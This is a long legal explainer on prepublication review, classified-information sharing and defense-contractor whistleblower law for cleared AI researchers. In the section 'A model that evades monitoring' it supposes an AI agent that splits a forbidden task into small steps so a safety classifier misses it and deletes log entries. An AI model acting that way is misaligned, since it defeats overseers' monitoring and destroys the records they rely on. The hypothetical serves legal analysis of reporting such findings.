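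Since July 2024, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence has set common rules for prepublication review at the intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025) reproduces the directive and a later memo explaining it. The directive applies to "industry personnel" if an intelligence agency sponsored their access to classified intelligence. It covers more than SCI, so it could apply to an AI researcher who reads only Secret intelligence reports on an NSA project. It probably doesn't cover a researcher whose access comes from a Defense Department office outside the intelligence community, though the department has its own review rules.

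The author must submit anything that a well-informed person with access "might reasonably deem to contain or be derived from" classified intelligence. Under the 2025 memo, the test is what a reasonable clearance holder who knows the subject might conclude. An author with a factual basis for thinking the material is unclassified, such as an official public statement, does not have to submit it. The memo rejects some readers' interpretation that they had to submit everything because nobody can know what a fully informed person would think.

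A researcher can probably publish a blog post about deceptive behavior in language models without review if it draws only on published papers. If the post describes how models mishandle conflicting intelligence reports, and the researcher has watched a model do this on an intelligence network, the researcher should submit the post to the agency first.

It is less clear whether the directive covers a conference paper written for an AI company. The directive applies to "non-official material", which it defines as work done in a personal capacity and then explains as work not done for the U.S. government. A paper written for an employer fits the second description but not quite the first, so a cautious researcher would submit it for review.

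The review goes like this for company staff:

1. The author asks the company's security office or DCSA which intelligence agency sponsored the clearance, and sends the draft there before showing it to a co-author, an editor or anyone else without authorized access.
2. The agency tries to answer within 30 business days, or 90 for a book. It should refer the draft to other agencies if their information is involved.
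3. If the review of a draft runs past 30 business days, the agency must explain the delay and send an update every four weeks.
4. An author whose request is denied has 60 business days to appeal, and the agency tries to decide the appeal within another 30.

Agencies face no penalty for missing these targets. Just Security calls the lack of firm deadlines the directive's "fatal flaw" and reports that reviews of books have taken years, with some authors giving up and others publishing without review. Even a review that meets its target can take thirty business days, or six weeks. A warning about a newly released AI model could be out of date by then, although the directive tells agencies to handle short, time-sensitive pieces as fast as practicable.

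An intelligence agency that approves a text may not take administrative action against the author for publishing it. That restriction doesn't bind other agencies. According to the directive, the Justice Department would likely take the approval into account, but the directive doesn't limit the department's power to prosecute.

Two researchers on one project may also have signed different wording, depending on when they joined. Under the 2024 directive, intelligence agencies must revise future agreements to match the new standard and let earlier signers switch. Just Security found that many agencies' policies had required far more than the signed agreements did. One policy covered anything intended for publication about "the ODNI, the IC, or national security".

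### *Snepp* and the profits of unreviewed writing

The Supreme Court set the penalty for skipping review in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to get the agency's approval before publishing anything about it, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. The Court still held that he had broken his promise and betrayed a position of trust, and it made him hand over his profits from the book.

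Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by two other justices, argued in dissent that the CIA would have had to clear Snepp's book if he had submitted it, so his profits didn't come from the breach. That seems a fair criticism of the remedy, but the majority was more concerned with deterring future breaches, and its rule still stands. In a suit filed in 2019, a federal court in Virginia applied the same remedy to Edward Snowden, who had worked for NSA contractors, over his memoir and paid speeches.

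A Justice Department regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) cites *Snepp* for the rule that failing to submit covered material is a breach even if the published text contains nothing classified. The duty also applies when the signer "causes or assists another person" to prepare the material, so a researcher bound by it can't avoid it by having an uncleared friend write the article.

*Snepp* matters less to someone who has signed only the SF 312. That form imposes no general duty to submit writing for government review before publication, and its profits clause covers only disclosures of classified information. Forfeiting profits is also a weak deterrent for most AI researchers, who earn nothing from a blog post. They have more reason to worry about losing their clearance.

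### The company's own confidentiality terms

A company's agreement can restrict much more than the disclosure of secrets. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, for example, barred departing staff from criticizing the company. However, under Section 883 of the 2021 defense authorization act (a note in Title 10 of the U.S. Code), a company can receive a Defense Department contract for goods or services only if it represents that it does not require employees to sign internal agreements that restrict them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse on a department contract to the department's authorized investigators. It must also represent that it tells its employees about this limit.

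The department applies section 883 through a procurement clause that was already in use, according to *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, part of the department's supplement to federal procurement rules (DFARS). Toomey's *Time to Review Internal Confidentiality Agreements* notes that the clause, FAR 52.203-19, took effect in January 2017.

An AI company that bills the Defense Department for safety tests it never ran can't use an internal agreement to stop an engineer from reporting the false billing to the department's Inspector General. But if the company ran every test and the model is still dangerous, the engineer may have no waste, fraud or abuse to report. Section 883 also covers only reports to authorized investigators, not to a journalist, an outside evaluator or the company's own board, though other statutes may protect some of those reports.

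The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017) excludes from its definition agreements that employees sign "at the behest of a Federal agency." The ban therefore does not cover the government's own forms (the SF 312, the SCI agreement and the special access agreement), which is why the separate whistleblower statement in those forms matters. The ban also protects only reports made "lawfully," so an engineer who reports fraud on a classified project may give the classified details only to an investigator with authorized access, through a secure channel.

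Enforcement depends largely on the company's own statement, which a contracting officer may rely on unless there is reason to question it. Section 883 doesn't require anyone to read the agreements. It also refers to contracts "for the procurement of goods or services", so whether it covers an AI company's deal depends on the deal's legal form. The defense whistleblower statute also protects the employees it covers, because no agreement or condition of employment can waive the rights it gives them.

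Employees may misunderstand what these agreements forbid. A researcher who remembers only the penalties from the briefing, for example, may keep quiet about things that all the agreements permit. The government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* answers signers' questions but invites each organization to add its own guidance, so staff at two AI companies may hear different explanations of the same form.

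The texts also don't show how often anyone enforces them. *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreements*, a 1988 review by GAO, the government's auditor, found that 2.5 million government employees had signed the standard form by the end of 1987, but the number of contractor employees who had signed was unknown. Court cases like Snepp's are an incomplete record of enforcement, since a company or agency can punish someone without suing, by ending their job or access.

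### One failure on two networks

Suppose a cleared researcher at an AI company is supporting a model on a secret military network. The researcher sees the model invent a source several times when an analyst asks it for a second source to confirm a report. A week later, on an ordinary laptop, the researcher gives the public version of the model some news articles and asks for a second source, and it invents one again.

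The researcher may share different parts of what they now know with different people. The entries below assume that no official has yet ruled on any of it.

| Recipient | The public model invents sources | It also does so on the secret network | The analyst's prompts, the outputs and the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared colleague who needs to know | Yes | Yes, in a secure setting | Yes, in a secure setting |
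| Uncleared safety team | Probably | No | No |
| Outside evaluator | Probably, if the company's terms allow it | No | No |
| Researcher's own lawyer | Probably | No, without government permission | No, without government permission |
| Journalist | Perhaps, but the company's terms and any review duty apply | No | No |

The middle column might turn out to be unclassified. An official could decide that it would harm nobody to reveal that a model makes the same mistake on a military network as everywhere else. The researcher can't make that decision alone, and must ask and withhold the information until an official approves its release.

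A clearance alone doesn't entitle an outside evaluator to receive a company's classified information. Under eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, a company may share classified information with another contractor only to further a contract or another purpose of the government customer, unless the customer authorizes the disclosure where the contract requires authorization. A cleared evaluator the company hired to test the public model may have no part in the military project.

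Attorney-client privilege keeps a conversation confidential, but it doesn't authorize the lawyer to receive classified information. The same regulation bars a company from giving classified information to attorneys hired solely to represent it in a court case unless the responsible agency authorizes the disclosure. Under the intelligence directive, a covered person may not show unreviewed material to outsiders, including "legal counsel." The researcher can still tell a lawyer, "I have a concern about a classified project, and I need to know whom I may tell." That is often enough for the lawyer to identify the right office and ask for permission to hear more.

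The first column looks safe, since anyone with an account could find the same failure. eCFR's *Classification* supports this. Only a government official can make an original classification decision. The government can generally classify information that a company develops outside a classified contract only if the information incorporates classified information the company already had, and the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. An ordinary user's discovery about a public chatbot wouldn't meet those conditions. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because the Energy Department can classify some of it even when a private party generated it. A public model that produced workable nuclear weapon designs would therefore raise a different problem from one that invents sources.

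Unlike an ordinary user, though, this researcher ran the test because of what happened on the secret network. Company staff must carry over a classification marking when they "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" classified information. One official might see the laptop test as the secret observation in a new form, while another might see only a fact about a public product. The second view seems stronger if the test used no classified material and the researcher does not say what prompted it, but the researcher bears the risk of being wrong.

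The government customer's classification guide should help, since it must identify which elements of the contract need protection, but it may not mention model failures. The executive order on classification allows officials to classify "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security, and a model that invents sources for military analysts could count as a vulnerable system. The public already knows that several companies' models run on classified networks. If a researcher known to work on one of these deployments tells the safety team to test urgently for invented sources, the team may well infer that the model invented sources in classified work.

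The safest course is to ask the security officer, in a secure setting, to get a ruling from the government customer on both the laptop test and the general fact that the failure occurs on the secret network. If the safety team finds the problem independently in the meantime, the researcher could help fix the public model but couldn't confirm that the military's version has the same fault. The team might rank it as a minor bug and schedule the fix for next quarter, while the researcher knows analysts are relying on invented sources now.

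## What the defense contractor whistleblower statute protects

Suppose the researcher tells the Pentagon's contracting officer that the model is inventing sources, instead of waiting for next quarter. If the company fires the researcher for it, the law most likely to help is 10 U.S.C. 4701, the whistleblower statute for employees of defense contractors. Congress passed the first version in 1986 and has widened it several times. The current version forbids a company to fire, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee as a reprisal for certain disclosures. Section 4701 protects a disclosure only if it concerns one of five subjects and goes to one of seven kinds of recipient, however accurate and important it is.

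The statute excludes work for intelligence agencies, and it may not cover the prototype agreements that AI companies signed in 2025. The examples below involve an ordinary Defense Department contract.

### Who has protection, and for reporting what

Section 4701 covers employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees of the department and NASA, as well as people who work for either agency under personal services contracts. The text does not require the employee to hold a clearance or to work on the defense contract. A product engineer who has no role in the Pentagon project is still "an employee of a contractor" if the engineer's employer holds the contract. But if an AI company puts its government work in a subsidiary, the parent company's staff may not be covered.

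An employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of these:

- gross mismanagement of the department's contracts or grants
- gross waste of its money
- abuse of authority in connection with one of those contracts or grants
- violation of a law, rule or regulation that bears on such a contract or grant, including during bidding or negotiation
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

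Because the test is reasonable belief, an employee who turns out to be wrong can still have protection.

The danger category is the most useful one for AI safety staff because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law or wasted money. The other four categories all refer to the department's contracts, grants or funds, but this one doesn't. Read literally, it would protect a defense contractor's employee who reports a danger in a consumer chatbot. The wording favors the employee, though a company could argue that Congress meant only dangers from contract work, since the law is about contractors.

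The statute doesn't define "substantial", "specific" or "public". The meaning of "public" could matter a great deal for a military model, because the people at risk may be American soldiers or civilians in a foreign city, and the text leaves unclear whether either group counts.

The statute protects people for disclosing information, and for starting a legal proceeding about waste, fraud or abuse on a contract or giving evidence in one. It doesn't protect them for refusing to do the work. An engineer who won't run the model for an operation, and gives no reason, has no claim under section 4701. If the engineer first explains to the company's ethics officer that the operation is illegal, that can be a protected disclosure, but the company may say it fired the engineer for the refusal.

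### Who can receive the report

The seven kinds of recipient are:

1. a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
2. an Inspector General
3. the Government Accountability Office (GAO)
4. a Defense Department employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract
5. an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
6. a court or grand jury
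7. a manager or other employee of the company who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

The statute's list of people who can receive a protected disclosure leaves out journalists, the public, outside evaluators, ordinary colleagues and most of the military personnel who use the model. An engineer posted to a combatant command might warn the colonel who runs the targeting cell, since the colonel can stop using the model right away. That conversation probably isn't a protected disclosure unless the colonel also helps manage the contract. The engineer would also need to tell the contracting officer, who may be in another state and have no authority over the operation.

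A general counsel or head of compliance clearly fits the seventh description. A head of AI safety may not, because "misconduct" usually refers to what people do, and a safety team may be responsible only for what models do. An AI company could remove most of this doubt by giving its safety leads written responsibility for receiving and investigating reports of misconduct, though this would help only with reports made to those leads.

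It is unclear whether the statute protects a subcontractor's employee who reports to the prime contractor. Suppose an AI company supplies a model to Palantir for a Pentagon project, and one of the AI company's engineers reports fraud to Palantir's compliance office. The statute covers reports to officials of "the contractor, subcontractor" and other listed entities, without saying that the officials must work for the engineer's own employer. The engineer therefore has a reasonable argument for protection, though a report to the Inspector General would avoid the uncertainty.

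### What happens when the report is classified

Under the Defense Department's procurement rules (DFARS), nothing in the whistleblower rules "provides any rights to disclose classified information not otherwise provided by law". This limit comes from section 827(h) of the 2013 defense authorization act. An employee may therefore commit a security violation by disclosing classified details, even if the statute covers both the recipient and the subject.

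| Recipient | Before giving classified details |
|---|---|
| Congress | Members don't need clearances, but their aides do. Agencies have long claimed the right to approve such disclosures first. |
| Inspector General | The employee should ask for a cleared investigator and a secure channel. A special access program may require someone already on its list. |
| GAO | The same checks apply to its auditors. |
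| Contract official | This person often has access already, but may not have it for every part of the project. |
| Law enforcement | A cleared FBI agent with a need to know may be able to hear it. A local police officer almost certainly can't. |
| Court or grand jury | The employee can't put it in an ordinary filing. Lawyers have to arrange special handling with the government. |
| Company official | The official needs a clearance and a need to know. The ethics office may have neither. |

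The safest first contact with the Inspector General's office is unclassified. The employee could say, "I have evidence of a violation on a classified Defense Department contract and need to speak to a cleared investigator." But this message contains so little information that it may not count as disclosing evidence. If the company finds out and fires the employee before the secure meeting, the employee may have to argue that the first contact was already a protected disclosure. Arranging the meeting quickly and keeping an unclassified record of when the employee requested it would reduce this risk.

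If an employee discloses classified details to someone without authorized access, the company has a separate reason to punish the employee. It can say it would have fired anyone for the same breach.

### Proving that it was a reprisal

Section 4701 takes its rules of proof from 5 U.S.C. 1221(e), which governs reprisal cases brought by federal employees. The employee must first show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment, though not necessarily the main one. The employee can do this by proving that the person who decided on the punishment knew of the disclosure, and that the punishment followed soon enough for a reasonable person to connect the two.

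The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. This standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

Suppose an engineer reports on 11 January that the company billed the department for safety tests it never ran. The engineer's manager learns of the report on 14 January and fires the engineer on 1 February. Those dates would probably be enough for the first step. The company has a good defense if it can produce a December plan to close the whole project and then lets everyone on the project go. It will struggle to defend the firing if it dismisses only the engineer, whose last review was excellent.

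This standard favors employees, but secrecy can reduce that advantage. The email showing that the manager knew may be on a classified network that neither the engineer, whose account has been closed, nor the engineer's lawyer can access.

### From the complaint to a jury

The statute sets a timetable, which would run like this for the same engineer in 2027:

| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
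| 11 January 2027 | Engineer reports the false billing to the contracting officer | |
| 1 February 2027 | Company fires the engineer | A complaint must follow within three years |
| 3 March 2027 | Engineer files a reprisal complaint with the Defense Department's Inspector General | |
| 30 August 2027 | Inspector General's report is due | 180 days after the complaint |
| 29 September 2027 | Agency head's decision is due, if the report arrived on its last day | 30 days after the report |
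| 30 September 2027 | Engineer can sue if there is still no order | 210 days have passed since the complaint |
| Late September 2029 | Engineer's last chance to sue | Two years after the right to sue arose |

The January report doesn't start any of these time limits. The engineer has to file a separate complaint about the firing with the Inspector General. DFARS requires a signed complaint that identifies the company, the contract, the disclosure and its recipient, the reprisal and its date, and "the violation of law, rule, or regulation giving rise to the disclosure". Someone who reported a danger that broke no law has no violation to identify. Since the statute doesn't require one in such a case, it makes sense to describe the danger and cite the statute's wording.

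The Inspector General must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to allege a prohibited reprisal, or repeats a matter that the engineer has already taken to a court or another agency. The office can't reveal information about the engineer without the engineer's consent, unless federal law requires the disclosure or it is necessary for the investigation. The company still learns of the complaint when an investigation opens, because the Inspector General notifies it.

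If the investigation runs late, the Inspector General can ask the engineer for up to 180 more days. A full extension would make the report due on 26 February 2028 and delay the right to sue until late March. The engineer can refuse and go to court after day 210. The extension might be worth the wait if the investigation is going well, since the finding is admissible at trial whether or not it favors the engineer.

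The agency head who rules on the complaint runs the department that awarded the contract, and the original report may have embarrassed them personally. A lawsuit avoids this conflict of interest because the court decides the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury. The engineer sues the company, not the department. If the agency head denies relief early, the engineer can sue at once, and the two-year deadline for suing runs from the date of the denial. If the engineer hears nothing, waiting for a late decision is risky because the two years may already be running.

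Under a DoD memo, contracting officers have used a revised version of the department's procurement rules since 1 February 2026. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* describes the changes to this part as mostly plain-language edits, with a slight revision to the passage on remedies. *Warfighting at Warp Speed Part 4 DFARS Overhaul*, by the law firm PilieroMazza, describes the revision as a change to the procedure for going to court. A procurement rule can't override the deadlines Congress set in the statute.

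### What the employee can win

If the agency head finds a reprisal, he or she can order the company to undo it and reinstate the engineer with back pay, other compensatory damages and lost benefits. The company can also be ordered to pay the engineer's reasonable legal costs. AI staff often receive much of their pay in shares, so a dispute over damages could center on stock that would have vested after the firing. The statute doesn't mention stock, but it provides for the "terms and conditions of employment" that would have applied without the reprisal.

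The company has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court and must obey it in the meantime unless the court pauses it. If the company disobeys, the department must ask a court to enforce the order, and the engineer may do so too. The court can then add exemplary damages, which are meant to punish the company. These remedies don't restore a security clearance, so an engineer could win back a job that requires access to classified information and still be unable to do it.

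Employees can't waive their rights under section 4701, so an AI company can't avoid the statute through an exit agreement or a handbook policy. It may still be able to keep a claim from going to a jury by using an arbitration agreement. The current text has no provision on arbitration, and a federal appeals court held in 2020 that an employee's arbitration agreement still applied to a claim under the similar statute for civilian contracts.

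The statute forbids a reprisal even if a department official asked for it. If a government program manager dislikes an engineer's report and suggests that someone else take over, the company can't use that request as an excuse. The statute makes an exception for a "nondiscretionary directive" that lies within the official's authority. If an authorized official orders the company to take the engineer off the project, the company may have a defense for the removal, but firing an engineer who could move to unclassified work would be harder to justify. The agency head can consider disciplining the official who made the request, but doesn't have to.

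### A bill in Congress, and the statute for civilian agencies

Congress is close to changing several of these rules. The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, S. 4631, on 21 May 2026, and the House passed its own version by voice vote on 20 July, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). On 2 December the House passed the Senate's bill with an amendment, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026) reports. The bill is not yet law and now goes back to the Senate.

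The May text (printed in congress.wiki's *Record*, 2026) and the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, 2026) would make the same main changes to section 4701. Both would protect an employee who refuses an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation related to a contract. An engineer would be protected for refusing to run an illegal search, but not for refusing a lawful order that seemed reckless. Both would bar companies from using arbitration agreements signed before a dispute to keep these claims out of court. They would also remove the exception for government directives by placing any request for a reprisal outside an official's authority.

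Former employees would gain protection too, if they made their disclosure before leaving. This could help someone whose old company retaliates later, perhaps with a false reference, but not a researcher who resigns before reporting. The Senate's version would bring intelligence work under the statute, while the House's July version would leave it out.

AI companies also work for civilian agencies, as Anthropic did when it evaluated a model with the Department of Energy. A different statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers contracts and grants from those agencies. A fact sheet from the U.S. House of Representatives describes nearly the same protections, with the same burden of proof and the same deadlines for complaining and suing. The main difference is who receives the report and the complaint. A contract official who receives the original report must work at the relevant agency. The complaint goes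 to the Inspector General of the agency that awarded the contract, and the head of that agency decides it. An engineer with projects for both the Pentagon and the Energy Department needs to know which contract a problem concerns before reporting it to a contracting officer.

### A breach of the contract's limits on use

OpenAI's February agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. Suppose a cleared researcher sees officers using the model to trace the movements of thousands of Americans through location data the government bought from a broker. The researcher tells the contracting officer, and the company fires the researcher.

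If the surveillance is illegal, the researcher has a strong claim, because the statute covers violations of law related to a department contract, even when the company isn't the violator. But the government may believe it can lawfully search data it has bought. In that case the officers may have broken only the contract, and a contract term isn't a "law, rule, or regulation".

The researcher could instead allege abuse of authority, which the statute defines as an "arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority" inconsistent with the department's mission or with "the successful performance" of a contract. Accepting a limit in writing and then having staff ignore it arguably fits that definition. The official would answer that a lawyer approved the search, that it served the mission, and that "mass surveillance" means something narrower than the researcher thinks. After the dispute with Anthropic,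 the department could also point out that from the start it has wanted AI companies to permit all lawful uses.

Section 4701 probably protects a report of a knowing and concealed breach of contract. It is much less likely to protect a report that rests on an honest disagreement about the contract's wording. The researcher may not have seen that wording, and could make the report safer by describing what the officers did and naming any law their conduct might break, as well as the contract term.

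The case is simpler when the company itself breaks the contract's terms. If it switches off a safety classifier that the contract requires and keeps billing for it, an employee can report possible fraud.

### A model that evades monitoring

Now suppose the researcher tests an AI agent on a classified system and finds that the agent breaks a forbidden task into small steps so that the classifier never flags it. The agent also deletes some log entries. The researcher reports this to the company's compliance chief, who has the necessary clearance.

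If testing shows that an AI agent deceives its users, the model has not committed misconduct in the statute's sense, and finding the fault may only mean that the testing works. If the company has already told the Department of Defense and begun a fix, a researcher who reports the deception will find it hard to identify any mismanagement or violation, and would have to rely on danger to the public. That argument is strong if the agent helps choose targets or controls equipment, because the researcher can describe who could get hurt and how. It is weak if the agent formats travel forms, even though the deception might worry a safety researcher just as much.

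The company's response may provide a better basis for a report. An agent that deletes logs on a classified system run by the company may well have caused a cyber incident that Part 117 requires the company to report. If managers decide not to report it, the researcher can report a suspected violation of a regulation. The researcher can likewise report a company that assures the department in writing that its monitoring works after its own tests showed otherwise. The researcher would then be reporting people for hiding a result, which is much closer to the misconduct that contractor whistleblower laws usually address.

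### A forecast of catastrophic risk

In the last case, the researcher uses the classified work and published research to estimate a 10 percent chance that the company's next model will cause a catastrophe within ten years. The researcher sends this estimate to a congressional committee without any classified details.

The statute lists Congress as a recipient of protected disclosures, and its danger category doesn't require that anyone broke the law. A 10 percent chance of a catastrophe is surely "substantial", if the estimate is right. The researcher needs only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and could support it by showing that other experts have reached similar conclusions.

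The forecast may not be "specific" enough, because it doesn't identify what the model will do, who will suffer or when in those ten years it will happen. In 2010 the Federal Circuit, interpreting the same phrase in the law for federal employees, considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. The forecast is very strong on seriousness but weak on timing, and the company would attack the 10 percent probability as a guess. It could also argue that a forecast is an opinion, while the statute protects the disclosure of "information" that is evidence of a danger.

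The company would probably win if the researcher sent the committee only the number and a general argument. The researcher would have a much better claim if they sent the evidence behind the number, such as an unclassified test in which the model gave working instructions for making a pathogen in seven of ten attempts, along with the company's plan to release that model in June.

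## Whether the AI companies' agreements are covered

The researcher who sends that evidence to Congress has a claim under section 4701 only if their employer is a contractor in the statute's sense, and an AI company may not be one. The agreements that AI companies signed with the Defense Department in 2025 are "other transaction agreements", which Congress defined as transactions other than contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Section 4701 refers to contracts and grants. It also excludes much of the work companies do for intelligence agencies, where a law with weaker remedies applies.

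### What an other transaction agreement is

NASA began using these agreements after 1958. Congress gave the Defense Department authority to use them for research in 1989 and for prototypes in 1993, according to the department's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023). The agreements are meant to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work. *Other Transaction Agreements*, a training presentation from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lists slow purchasing, special accounting systems and government demands over intellectual property among the deterrents to commercial firms.

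The two sides negotiate most of the terms of an other transaction agreement, so someone has to ask for a clause about whistleblower rights. Procurement rules add that clause to ordinary defense contracts automatically.

The department's contract notice of June 2025 described OpenAI's award as a prototype other transaction agreement, and Anthropic described its own award the same way that July. The evidence for Google and xAI is less direct, but The Intercept found that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes and that their documents shared much of their wording. The four agreements very likely have the same legal form.

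Employees can often tell from the award number whether an agreement is an ordinary contract. OpenAI's is HQ0883-25-9-0012, and the Department of Defense reserves a 9 in the ninth position for prototype and production agreements of this kind. Ordinary contracts usually have a letter there. The June notice named OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a subsidiary, as the recipient. So even if the agreement counts as a contract, a safety researcher on the parent company's payroll might have to show that they work for the contractor.

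### The case that section 4701 leaves them out

For the purposes of section 4701, the U.S. Code defines a contract as one "awarded by the head of an agency" and a contractor as a "person awarded a contract with an agency". The law that authorizes prototype agreements, 10 U.S.C. 4022, describes them as transactions "other than a contract, grant, or cooperative agreement". Both laws are in Title 10, and courts tend to give a word the same meaning across related laws. A company would argue that Congress can't have meant "contract" in section 4701 to include prototype agreements, since section 4022 distinguishes them from contracts.

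The statute's history also supports the company's position. Congress expressly added grantees to section 4701 in 2014 and personal services contractors in 2016, and amended the section again in 2022 and 2024. It made the authority for prototype agreements permanent in 2015 but never amended section 4701 to include the companies that hold them. When Congress wanted a procurement law to cover these agreements, it said so in the statute, as it did by treating them as federal procurements under the Procurement Integrity Act, an ethics law.

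The department's 2023 guide doesn't mention section 4701, its old number (10 U.S.C. 2409) or whistleblowers. Its general rule is that a law applying "solely" to procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements doesn't apply to other transactions. DARPA lists some laws that apply to other transactions and some that don't, and section 4701 is on neither list. The list of what doesn't apply includes DFARS, the defense procurement rules that implement section 4701.

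In the early 2000s the department also advised its negotiators to consider including whistleblower protections in these agreements, especially with companies that usually did defense work. That advice would make little sense if the department thought the statute already applied.

### The case that they are contracts

An employee can rely on the same guide, in which the Department of Defense calls these agreements "legally valid contracts" and lists the claim that they are not contracts as a myth. They have all the legal elements of a contract, including offer, acceptance and consideration (something of value from each side), and either side can enforce them. They are not, however, procurement contracts.

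Section 4701 doesn't use the phrase "procurement contract", but section 883, the limit on company confidentiality agreements, refers to contracts "for the procurement of goods or services", so Congress evidently knows how to write the narrower phrase. The reference to the head of an agency is probably not much of an obstacle either, because agency heads delegate the signing of ordinary contracts too.

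The employee can also argue that prototype agreements serve the same purpose as procurement contracts. DARPA groups the two together as ways to acquire goods and services for the government's direct benefit. If a company bills for safety tests it never ran, taxpayers lose the same amount under either type of agreement. It would be odd for Congress to protect the staff of a university with a defense grant but not the staff of a company that puts AI on classified military networks.

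A weaker argument for coverage relies on the guide's statement that laws unrelated to the acquisition process, such as security and criminal laws, still apply. Section 4701 could be one of these laws because it regulates how companies treat their employees. However, it protects only people who work under contracts and grants, and the guide describes the laws that do not apply as those limited to contracts and grants.

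Courts have looked at the status of these agreements mainly in disputes between rival bidders. In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims refused to hear SpaceX's protest over Air Force rocket agreements because the agreements weren't procurement contracts and weren't closely enough connected to a procurement. In 2022 the same court agreed to hear a protest over a prototype power unit for Army helicopters because the prototype could lead to a production order. The later decision shows some willingness to look beyond what an agreement is called. But the law on bid protests covers anything "in connection with a procurement", a phrase that section 4701 doesn't contain.

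The company's reading is closer to the wording of the two laws, but the employee's better fits the purpose of a whistleblower statute. The guide doesn't bind a court, and the bid protest rulings don't settle the question. An employee whose company has only a prototype agreement can't safely assume that section 4701 applies, though the guide confirms that the security duties in Part 117 do apply.

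### Other routes to protection

Some employees don't need to settle whether their company's AI agreement is covered, because the company also holds an ordinary defense contract. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, for example, have held Pentagon cloud contracts since 2022. An engineer employed by the business that holds such a contract is a contractor's employee, whatever form the company's AI agreement takes.

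The engineer's protection would still depend on what they report, because a violation of law has to relate to a contract or grant, while a danger to the public doesn't. An engineer who reports an illegal search carried out with a model under the AI agreement might have no claim, but a colleague who reports that the same model endangers people might have a good one.

A subcontract could also protect employees. Anthropic's engineers may have had more protection when the company supplied Claude through Palantir than OpenAI's engineers have under a direct agreement. This depends on whether Palantir's own agreement was an ordinary contract and whether Anthropic was a subcontractor or just a software supplier. Section 4701 doesn't define "subcontractor".

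Protection could also begin partway through a project. After a successful prototype, the department can order production through either another agreement of the same type or an ordinary contract. If it chooses the contract, section 4701 would then cover the company's engineers, even if their work had not changed. The company would also have to tell its employees about their rights in writing, because DFARS requires a clause imposing this duty in all of the department's contracts, including those for commercial software.

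A separate law, the False Claims Act, protects employees who try to stop false demands for government money, "whether under a contract or otherwise". An employee fired for this can sue without first going to an Inspector General. The Act doesn't protect a researcher who reports a dangerous model that the company has described and billed for honestly.

The department and a company could also ban reprisals in their agreement. The government could enforce the ban, but the clause couldn't give a fired employee the complaint process and jury trial that section 4701 provides. A promise not to retaliate in the employee's own contract would probably be more useful, and an AI company could make one without the department's permission.

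### What the released papers show about employee rights

The Intercept's account of the released papers doesn't mention any clause on whistleblower rights, personnel clearances or review before publication. This is only weak evidence that no such clause exists, because the account is a news story about a long and heavily redacted release. The government redacted the oversight section in OpenAI's February amendment. It also redacted the descriptions of work added to the agreements later, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The oversight section could give cleared researchers a way to raise an alarm, or it could just as well require them to take every concern to a company executive.

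It is also hard to tell which text is in force. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version of amendment P00003 asking for "minimal refusal rates" was the signed one, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard that confirmation. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft.

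A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day, although the company calls the released text a draft. There is confusion even over a clause that both sides have discussed in public, so a whistleblower clause in the released pages wouldn't prove that the final agreement has one.

Under one public term that affects safety staff, all four companies agreed to take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers from their own upcoming models. Some employees will therefore warn the government about AI risks as part of their job. Suppose a manager deletes a warning from one of these forecasts and the researcher who wrote it gives it to the department anyway. Even if section 4701 applies, it would protect the researcher only if the warning went to someone responsible for overseeing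 the agreement, and an official who merely attended the exercise may not qualify.

### The 2026 classified deployments

OpenAI's deployment on classified networks probably has the same legal form as its 2025 deal. Biddle describes P00003 as an expansion of the original prototype agreement, and The Intercept describes the text of 27 February as an amended contract document. The number P00003 doesn't show whether the agreement is an other transaction or an ordinary contract, because the department numbers changes to both the same way.

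Google and xAI also reached follow-up deals to put the tools they had been developing onto classified networks, which suggests that those deals took the same form. There is less evidence about the form of the agreements with the other companies that signed in May 2026, because none of them was among the four with 2025 prototype agreements. An engineer at NVIDIA and an engineer at OpenAI could have the same clearance and work on the same network under different whistleblower laws.

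### The exclusion for intelligence work

Even an ordinary contract doesn't bring every report under section 4701. Subsection (e) excludes a disclosure by an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor or subcontractor if either of these is true:

- the disclosure relates to an activity of any part of the intelligence community
- the employee discovered the information during work for an intelligence agency

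The exclusion depends on the employer's customers as well as the employee's own work. If an engineer learns that the NSA is misusing a model, the exclusion doesn't apply as long as the engineer's company has no intelligence customers. Once the company signs a contract with any intelligence agency, the exclusion applies and, read literally, would remove section 4701's protection for reports about intelligence activities from everyone at the company, including people who never work on the contract.

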